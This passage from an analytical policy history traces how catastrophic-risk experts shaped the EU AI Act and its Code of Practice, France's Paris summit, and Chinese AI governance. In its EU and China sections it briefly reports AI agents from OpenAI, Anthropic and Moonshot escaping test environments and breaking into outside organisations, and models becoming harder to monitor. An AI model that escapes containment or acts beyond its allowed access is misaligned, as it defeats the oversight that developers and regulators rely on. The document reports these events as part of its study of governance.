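The experts' letters may have helped save binding rules, but Parliament had already voted for such rules in June, and its negotiators had strong reasons of their own to defend that text. No account of the talks shows a government changing its position because of a warning about catastrophe.

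### What the developer of a powerful model must do

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives all developers of general-purpose models duties on documentation and copyright. Those whose models carry "systemic risk" have further duties. A model falls into this category by default if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, and the Commission can add others.

| Extra duty | What the developer must do | Who had wanted something similar |
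|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Parliament in June 2023; Biden's order that October also drew on such tests |
| Risk mitigation | assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU | the Future of Life Institute in 2022, which asked for regular checks for new risks; Parliament in 2023 |
| Incident reporting | record serious incidents and promptly report them to the AI Office | the Commission in its 2021 draft, for high-risk systems |
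| Security | protect the model and its hardware from attackers | the Commission in 2021, for high-risk systems; Tegmark and France in 2022, for general-purpose ones |

Most of these duties adapt ordinary product-safety law, so the experts didn't invent them. Their influence is clearest in the Act's preamble, where lawmakers explain what "systemic risk" might mean. They list help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and failures to keep a model under control and in line with human intentions. They attribute these concerns to "international approaches". The deal on the Act came five weeks after the Bletchley summit, where governments had signed a declaration listing much the same risks.

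The experts had wanted more. The Future of Life Institute's proposal for outside assessment before sale was left out of the final Act, and a developer needs nobody's permission to release a model in Europe. The Act also does not mention the risk of human extinction, and CEPS was thankful for that.

### Bengio's part in the Code of Practice

The requirement to "assess and reduce systemic risks" does not specify what engineers must do. Lawmakers left the details to the code, and the Commission asked 13 independent experts to write it, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* notes. They wrote several drafts from autumn 2024, while about a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented.

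Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his two vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the British government's only frontier AI researcher in the spring of 2023. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that studies extreme risks, was a vice-chair of another group. Not all of the 13 came from these circles. Marietje Schaake, who chaired Anderljung's group, was a former member of the European Parliament known for criticising the power of technology companies.

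The authors divided the code into three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Companies that follow the safety chapter must, among other things:

- write a framework that explains how they will assess systemic risks and what level of risk they will accept;
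- examine every such model for four dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
- have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with some exceptions;
- send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before they release it;
- protect its weights from thieves, and track and report serious incidents.

They also have to decide who in the company will oversee, own, monitor and independently check the risks, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

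The experts' strongest claim to influence in Europe concerns loss of control. Parliament had left it off its list of risks in 2023, and lawmakers had put it only in the AI Act's preamble. The code of practice, which Bengio helped write, made it one of four risks that signatories have to assess. The frameworks are a less certain gain, because companies had already promised such documents at the Seoul summit. The code partly turned existing company practice into a standard that a regulator could check.

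The companies lobbied throughout. The Commission missed the code's legal deadline of 2 May 2025, shortly after the US government wrote to complain of "flaws" in the draft. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting and won a much weaker code. The two groups were most worried about lost protection from bias and other social harms. In Brussels, as in London and Washington, work on catastrophic risks survived better than work on these harms.

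The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies that don't sign have to prove in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, two years after fighting binding rules.

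Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, is on the Commission's list.

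### The digital omnibus spares the rules on models

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a bill to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts or medical devices from August 2028. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

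Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the rules on general-purpose models kept their timetable. Lawmakers even strengthened the AI Office. It alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises. The EU therefore postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which the Commission had planned from the start, but not the ones lawmakers had added later. This does not prove that lawmakers had come to share the experts' fears, because developers of general-purpose models had a finished code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

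The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, take a model off the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. British ministers have none of these powers over frontier models. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the British institute had more than 100 technical specialists.

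### The first enforcement test

Escapes by AI agents that summer soon gave the Commission a reason to use its powers. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to be more active, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

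The Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, and asked extra questions of those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

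By then some of the experts held posts under the Act. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had commented on the first draft in 2021, chairs the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. His vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who used to run The Future Society, an AI governance think tank. In November The Future Society, two other groups and Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about their own models, and that the EU has little capacity to check these reports, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

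That same month, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including some about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether it can punish either company, because the Act exempts research and both agents escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. If that argument fails, the Act will not cover a model that escapes before its release, which is one of the cases alignment researchers fear most.

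## How did France's own AI experts change the course of the Paris summit?

In Paris, the catastrophic-risk experts faced rival experts as well as the companies and cautious ministers they had mostly contended with in London, Washington and Brussels. Six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a commission of 15 specialists to advise her on AI. One of its chairs, Anne Bouverot, later organised the third summit in the series for President Emmanuel Macron, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its programme barely covered the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley.

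### A commission to put France in the race

Bouverot has a doctorate in computer science and used to run the GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association. Her co-chair was Philippe Aghion, an innovation economist who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The other members included LeCun, Arthur Mensch (the head of Mistral) and Cédric O (the former digital minister), as well as a law professor, a trade unionist and researchers from Inria, the national computing institute. None of the members was an expert on catastrophic risk.

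Borne's government asked the French AI commission to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", so the commission started from a question about industry. It heard from 600 experts and interested parties, consulted about 7,000 citizens through an app, and delivered its report in March 2024. *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) makes 25 recommendations and gives a cost for most of them. The table shows the largest items and two smaller ones that matter for safety.

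| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital technology and AI in public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | €3.6 billion |
| Data and AI in health care | €3 billion |
| A diplomatic initiative for world governance of AI | €300 million |
| Public and private capacity to evaluate AI systems | €15 million |

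The commission's whole plan came to €27 billion. Aghion told members of parliament that France had so far committed about €3 billion over eight years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). The commission wanted to spend about 13 times as much each year. It also proposed a €10 billion investment fund, with €3 billion of public money and €7 billion from private investors, mainly large companies.

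Evaluation would receive about one euro in every 1,800. Sunak had initially given his taskforce £100 million. The comparison shows how differently the two governments' advisers ranked the problem, although it is a little unfair because chip factories cost far more than laboratories and the commission expected private firms to do some of the testing.

Aghion and his colleagues feared that France would fall behind. They estimated, by analogy with electricity and earlier digital technology, that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to the country's yearly output within ten years. They also recalled that China was nearly as rich per head as Britain or France in the seventeenth century, when it turned away from trade and new technology, and was ten times poorer by 1900. They wrote that France had to rise to the challenge "or risk losing control of our future". The commission was referring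 to the United States and China, though alignment researchers use almost the same words about machines.

### How the commission argued about catastrophe

The commission called the first part of its report "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and said in one chapter that people should be vigilant but not afraid. People had once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which was nonsense, and that electricity would kill people in the street, which was a real danger that governments learned to manage. The commission expected AI to bring a similar mix of unfounded fears and manageable dangers.

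The commission then sorted the risks into three groups. *Risks of imperfection* include errors and bias. *Risks of malicious use* include cyberattacks and disinformation. *Systemic risks* affect society as a whole, and among these the commission worried most about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. Its chart of risks also has entries for biosecurity and "critical emergent behavior", so it had not overlooked the experts' concerns.

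But it gave them little weight. It said that no AI could yet outdo people at every task, let alone threaten humanity's existence. Such prospects might never come about and could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It said these prospects still called for vigilance, so France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

This is a reasonable position on the models of early 2024, but a weak reply to people who worried mostly about later ones. In another chapter the commission accepted that machines would surpass humans "in many, many areas". It thought this would happen gradually and did not discuss whether people could still control such machines. The dystopia it described there consisted of manipulated information, displaced workers and concentrated economic power.

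It also handled some evidence loosely. It attributed the 2023 warning about extinction to the pause letter, a separate document from another organisation. It said that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did, but the RAND study it cited dealt only with biological attacks. That study was fair evidence about the models RAND had tested. In May 2025, however, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons.

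The unfinished draft *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* complained that the commission had disregarded the opinions of many AI experts without justifying this. It still had a blank where the number of supporting experts would go. But the complaint is largely right, since neither of the commission report's chapters on these dangers addresses Bengio's or Hinton's arguments.

### Counter-experts or lobbyists?

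Unlike lobbyists, who argue for a client, the counter-experts on the French commission argued from their own knowledge and premises. Aghion had spent decades studying how innovation produces growth, and his team used data on French firms to test whether AI destroys jobs. LeCun's scientific standing matched Bengio's and Hinton's, and he disagreed with them about what present methods could lead to, so nobody could tell Macron that the experts all agreed.

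Several members also had money or a career at stake. Mensch ran Mistral, and Cédric O advised the company and held shares in it. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away the weights of its models, and Joëlle Barral worked for Google DeepMind. These four of the 15 members were tied to companies that built large models. Others came from Dassault Systèmes, Renault and Ikea, which had reasons to want good AI but did not sell such models. Bouverot advises technology companies, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, and spent 20 years at the telecoms company Orange.

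Some recommendations would have helped the members' companies. Mistral stood to gain from the investment fund, a tax credit for training models on computers in France, and public promotion of European AI. Mistral and Meta both had an interest in the commission's support for open models. Cédric O was on the commission when France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules for such models from the EU's AI Act.

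Other recommendations went against those interests. The commission wanted tougher competition policy, and named Google as one of three companies with too much of the cloud computing market. It also wanted developers to be open about their training data, and proposed a world organisation that could set binding standards for AI. The economists, researchers and trade unionist evidently had some say in the recommendations, and the commission described the result as a majority consensus.

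It is harder to tell whether Meta's interests shaped the views of a member like LeCun or whether he worked there because it suited the views he already held. He still thought fears of extinction were misplaced after he left Meta in late 2025, which suggests the belief was his own, although by then he had an AI company to promote. "Counter-experts" is the better description of the group, but the government was partly taking advice on subsidies and open models from people who stood to benefit from them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not just protecting its AI champions, and added that French public and expert opinion both favoured caution. The commission's own report cites a poll in which 68 per cent of French people wanted a pause in AI development.

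### From the report to the summit

The commission's report had already set out plans for the summit. It noted that existential risk had dominated at Bletchley, where France had stressed the benefits of AI as well as the risks. It suggested that the French position could bring countries together. Stéphane Piednoir, a senator who co-chaired the parliamentary hearing in March 2024, hoped for less science fiction and more action. At the hearing, Bouverot spoke of "reasoned optimism" and stressed social and environmental risks.

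Macron then made her his special envoy for what became the AI Action Summit. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she told a committee of deputies five days before the summit opened that it had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She thanked one deputy for noticing that the discussion had moved from science fiction to concrete cases. The table shows how far the discussion had moved since 2023.

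| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Subjects | risks of frontier AI | AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, world governance |
| Loss of control | had its own discussion session | not on the agenda |
| Text on dangers | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | trust and safety in general, and risks to reliable information |
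| Main new body or project | a scientific review of AI risks | a foundation for AI in the public interest |
| Britain and the United States | both signed | neither signed |

Bouverot defended the change in an interview before the summit. She said "There's no evidence of that risk today" about the possibility that AI could escape human control, and she called the time of Bletchley "a bit of a science fiction moment". She did warn, in a later Q&A with Context, that AI could quickly worsen what social media does to children. About 18 months after the summit, AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

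The summit's programme clearly reflected the commission's ideas. The commission had asked France to use the summit to promote AI for the common good, an open ecosystem, better knowledge of AI's effects on work, and common safety standards. It had also wanted France to lead on AI's environmental impact. Bouverot arranged sessions on work and on trust, and a coalition for sustainable AI.

The clearest match is in the funding. The commission had proposed an international fund for public interest AI with about €500 million a year, and the foundation that Bouverot presented to the deputies was to have the same amount, €2.5 billion over five years. The foundation launched as Current AI, with $400 million, under Martin Tisné, who had sat on the commission.

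The commission failed in its most ambitious aim, which was for governments to lay the foundations of a World AI Organization in Paris. States would have held half the seats, and researchers, companies and others the rest. Instead, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups mapped the needs of AI governance, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its chairs, Singh and Verdier. Safety frameworks were one item on a list that ran from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

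So the person who had helped to write the commission's ideas took them up on a large scale in Paris. It is less certain whether the commission changed what Macron would otherwise have done. France had set out its position at Bletchley, and taken a side in the dispute over the AI Act, months before the commission reported. Macron would probably have held a summit about opportunity anyway. But without the commission, he would have had fewer worked-out projects to present there and less scientific authority for leaving the catastrophic risks aside.

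The dates also show that Donald Trump did not set the agenda. Singh and Verdier's group met for seven months before the summit, so it must have started around July 2024, when Biden was still president. Bouverot told the deputies that she had settled the round-table titles well before Trump's first weeks back in office. The Council of the European Union's note *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that the final statement was circulating among member states by 7 February, four days before the American vice-president spoke.

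### Vance's speech and two refusals

J. D. Vance spoke on the second day, on his first foreign trip as vice-president. His subject, he told the audience, was AI opportunity and not AI safety, which had given an earlier summit its name, as Shivaram (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), he set out four priorities:

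- keeping American AI the best in the world;
- avoiding excessive regulation;
- removing ideological bias from AI;
- making sure that AI helps workers.

Vance added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", a remark that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes with approval. But he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. Raji had had a similar suspicion about the foundation-funded experts in Washington two years earlier.

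The Associated Press (2025) took Vance's speech as a rebuke to Europe. But he and his hosts had fairly similar views on catastrophic risk. Both wanted to talk about opportunity, and both thought earlier summits had dwelt too much on danger. They disagreed about European regulation and how much governments should cooperate. Vance said he wanted to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the discussions, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025).

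Signatories of the final statement promised to make AI more accessible, open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and to cooperate on governing it. According to its opening note, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses, as the earlier summits did. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories. China signed, as it had at Bletchley.

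The United States did not sign the summit declaration and gave no detailed reason. Vance's attack on foreign rules for American companies came closest to explaining the decision. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the declaration's title were also unlikely to appeal to an administration that was fighting both ideas at home.

A British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. This official explanation differed from the American objection, which was to too much regulation. Some observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. They may be right, but the complaint about security is consistent with what ministers did three days later, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

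The investment announcements got more attention than the statement. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would mobilise €200 billion, according to a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The French figure alone was four times the cost of the commission's whole plan, though it was a total of investors' promises. Three weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a much lower cost, and a day later Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. The French prime minister used DeepSeek to make the same argument the commission had made the year before. In his foreword to the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), he wrote that DeepSeek had restarted the race and that France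 and Europe could not let others leave them behind.

The catastrophic-risk experts were dismayed. Bengio said that, given the science, leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and had missed their chance to do so at the summit. Russell spoke of negligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a missed opportunity, because he thought extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027 and governments were moving too slowly. His criticism is a little more telling because his company would have gained from some of the spending that other executives were celebrating in Paris.

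### What the safety experts still obtained

On 31 January, ten days before the summit, the French government announced its own national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA. It is a partnership of four existing bodies, among them Inria and the national cybersecurity agency, and has no separate legal status. The prime minister's national security secretariat and a department of the economics ministry steer it. It studies risks to national security, tests how reliable AI models are, and represents France in the international network of institutes that Britain had started.

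Catastrophic-risk experts could count this as a gain, since they had wanted every leading country to have such an institute. But the counter-experts had also asked for evaluation. The commission had recommended shared testing capacity and advised against making one French "AI Safety Office" responsible for enforcing the whole AI Act. A partnership between existing agencies is close to what it had in mind. France thus adopted a version of the British idea that people on both sides could support, without a head as powerful as Hogarth or a budget on the British scale.

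Two earlier promises were also due by the Paris summit. Bengio and his colleagues had published the first full *International AI Safety Report* at the end of January, in time for ministers to read it, and several companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The signatories of the Paris statement praised both earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, presented the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. But the statement built on them only formally, because governments made no new commitment about the most dangerous models.

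Macron's team stayed in place, unlike Sunak's or Biden's. Bouverot was still his special envoy for AI in 2026, according to the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*.

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. The event was renamed the AI Impact Summit but continued the approach taken in Paris, with a programme about people, the planet and progress. Safety was one of seven themes. This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration, which was voluntary and committed them to little.

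## Did Chinese scientists gain or lose access over the same years?

Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophic risks from AI gained access to their government after 2023 and, unlike most of their Western colleagues, still had it in late 2026. Officials adopted some of the scientists' language, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival. The scientists' influence is much harder to show, because the Party chooses which experts its leaders hear and does not publish drafts of its decisions.

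### How scientific advice reaches Chinese leaders

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that academics fill most of the Chinese government's advisory bodies and that business leaders have less say than in Washington, where company executives often dominate debates about AI policy. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A leading Chinese academic therefore works much closer to the state than Bengio did in London or Brussels.

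Scientists can reach the leadership in several ways:

- The national academies of science and engineering elect distinguished researchers as academicians, whose standing helps them win seats on advisory bodies.
- Ministries appoint expert committees, such as the Ministry of Science and Technology's committee on AI governance.
- State-linked institutes, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, test models, write policy papers and host conferences.
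- A few experts lecture to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in "collective study sessions".

A lecture at a Politburo study session is good evidence that a scientist has access to China's leaders, but poor evidence that the scientist influences them. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the sessions as closely scripted. President Xi Jinping, who leads the Party, sets the topic. Party staff choose a lecturer and work on the text with them, sometimes through three rehearsals. One professor said his lecture took more than three months to prepare. The purpose is usually to settle and publicise Xi's view, although a session sometimes comes before new policy.

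### The scientists

| Name | Position | Record on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing; China's only Turing Award winner | told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated" |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua; former president of the search company Baidu | senior adviser to Bengio's International AI Safety Report |
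| Xue Lan | heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; chaired the science ministry's committee | wrote a 2023 paper on extreme risks with Bengio, Hinton and Yao |
| Zeng Yi | professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs a Beijing safety institute | signed the 2023 extinction statement; warned the UN Security Council |
| Gao Wen | dean at Peking University; directs a large state laboratory | co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence |
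| Zheng Nanning | professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University; academician | has called AI a double-edged sword |

Gao and Zheng are the only experts who have lectured the Politburo on AI, Gao in 2018 and Zheng in 2025. According to ChinaTalk, Xi's chosen experts resemble Bengio and Hinton more than LeCun, but this overstates the resemblance. Gao published his paper three years after his lecture, and in 2024 he described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Zheng works mainly on computer vision and has rarely discussed large models in public, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*. Yao fits the description better, but Xi praised him in a public letter for his scientific work, not his warnings.

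Gao's lecture also shows that some of these scientists had access to the top of the Party well before ChatGPT. But in 2023, they began speaking about catastrophe more often and more urgently. That June, the Beijing Academy held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists.

### From a ministry committee to Xi's own initiative

In September 2021 Xue's committee published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same words. This is some of the better evidence that experts' ideas reached China's leaders, because an identifiable expert committee used the wording first.

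But senior officials had talked for years about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes such texts hard to interpret. Xi's drafters may have borrowed from the committee or reworded an existing slogan. Their drafts, or a memo recording who proposed the sentence, would show which.

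A few weeks later China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and former AI researcher, to the Bletchley Park summit and signed its declaration. Chinese scientists may have encouraged the government to go. But Sheehan points out that officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, and they gave up nothing by signing. Fifteen months later China also signed the Paris statement, which barely mentioned catastrophic risks, and this suggests that being included in the negotiations was reason enough to sign.

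### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists also worked outside government. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the first, in England in October 2023, participants called for coordinated action to keep uncontrolled AI development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines for developers.

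The head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the Beijing statement. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have since signed a domestic version from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry.

The scientists clearly chose the words of the dialogues' statements themselves. It is less clear whether the government was listening to them or using them to show foreigners that China takes safety seriously. Evidence that officials later asked participants for advice, and followed it even when that meant giving something up, would suggest the government was listening. But the way one phrase was later used suggests that the dialogues were mainly for show. In July 2024 Xue and others published a report that called AI safety a "global public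 good", and a later dialogue in Venice repeated the idea. Xi's staff may have taken the phrase from Xue, but when Xi spoke of an "international public good" in April 2025, he meant AI itself, which China would help poorer countries to adopt.

### The Third Plenum asks for oversight

In July 2024 the Party's leaders met for the Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for the next five years. In their published decision they called for "oversight systems" to keep AI safe. Sheehan concludes that they had large-scale dangers in mind, not censorship, because the clause follows food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage on public safety, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere.

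The Party's explanations were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not loss of control, which one would expect it to mention if Yao or Xue had been behind the clause. A provincial official, however, wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, about research on "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large models. Knowing which ministry or adviser proposed the clause would help in judging the two scientists' influence, as would a later regulation defining the risks it covered. As of spring 2025, ChinaTalk could find no real oversight system that had come out of the clause.

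### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Scientists had more influence on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in 2023, Chinese experts wanted one too. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and in September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a Chinese network whose name was nearly the same as CnAISDA's. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, presented the association at the Paris summit in February 2025. She said it had government support.

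At its launch, CnAISDA circulated a text asking for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". French and Indian officials had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

The scientists had campaigned for such a body before the government showed any public interest, so they probably helped bring it about. But they did not get a British-style institute. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget, and no sign that the association would test models itself, although some of its member institutes do. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government mainly wanted a way into international discussions. Internal papers on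 why officials approved the association could confirm this suspicion, and a later grant of money or testing powers would be evidence against it.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

Two months after the Paris summit, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20* calls his remarks one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

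According to CSET's translation of the official summary, Xi mostly stressed self-reliance and said China should be "strongly oriented toward applications". A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* thought the core goal was wide adoption of AI. The timing fits that reading. If the session took three months to prepare, the work would have started in January, when DeepSeek's new model had made Chinese leaders more confident.

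Zheng gave the lecture and made suggestions, but his interests make him an unlikely source for the passage on risk. ChinaTalk compares the passage with CnAISDA's request for early warning thresholds, and concludes that the thinking of Yao and Xue had reached the top of the Party. The two are similar, but Xi's staff could simply have applied China's usual formula for disasters to AI. In the Third Plenum's passage on public safety, the Party had already asked for "monitoring, early warning" against biological dangers and for better emergency response. Even then, Xue might have contributed, since he lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. The text of Zheng's lecture, or a draft of Xi's remarks from before CnAISDA's launch, would help show which explanation is right.

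### Loss of control in the regulator's framework

Texts from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, are closer to what alignment researchers write. In September 2024 the agency guided the release of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

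In version 2.0, released in September 2025, they added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Version 3.0, which was out by October 2026, included a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

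The strongest evidence that Chinese officials took up the scientists' ideas is their description of a system that suddenly becomes more intelligent, gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. That sequence comes from research on AI risk, whereas any official might choose phrases such as "human control" and "early warning". Gao's 2021 paper had described a similar "intelligence explosion" and said the default result would be catastrophic. Officials could also have read about it in foreign work, so crediting particular Chinese scientists would require a list of the drafters and their sources.

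The frameworks are guidance, not law, but the subject has begun to appear in firmer texts. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a new article commits the state to improving risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI and to supporting its development. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

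### From the Hugging Face attack to the Qiushi essay

At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control" and again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He was combining phrases from 2023 and 2025, so he was not necessarily responding to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month.

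Party writers did use the attack as an example. A week later, Zhong (2026) described it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of the theory journal *Qiushi*, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also gave LeCun's opposing view and blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, but mentioned no Chinese scientist. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

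On 16 November, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals different from those people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

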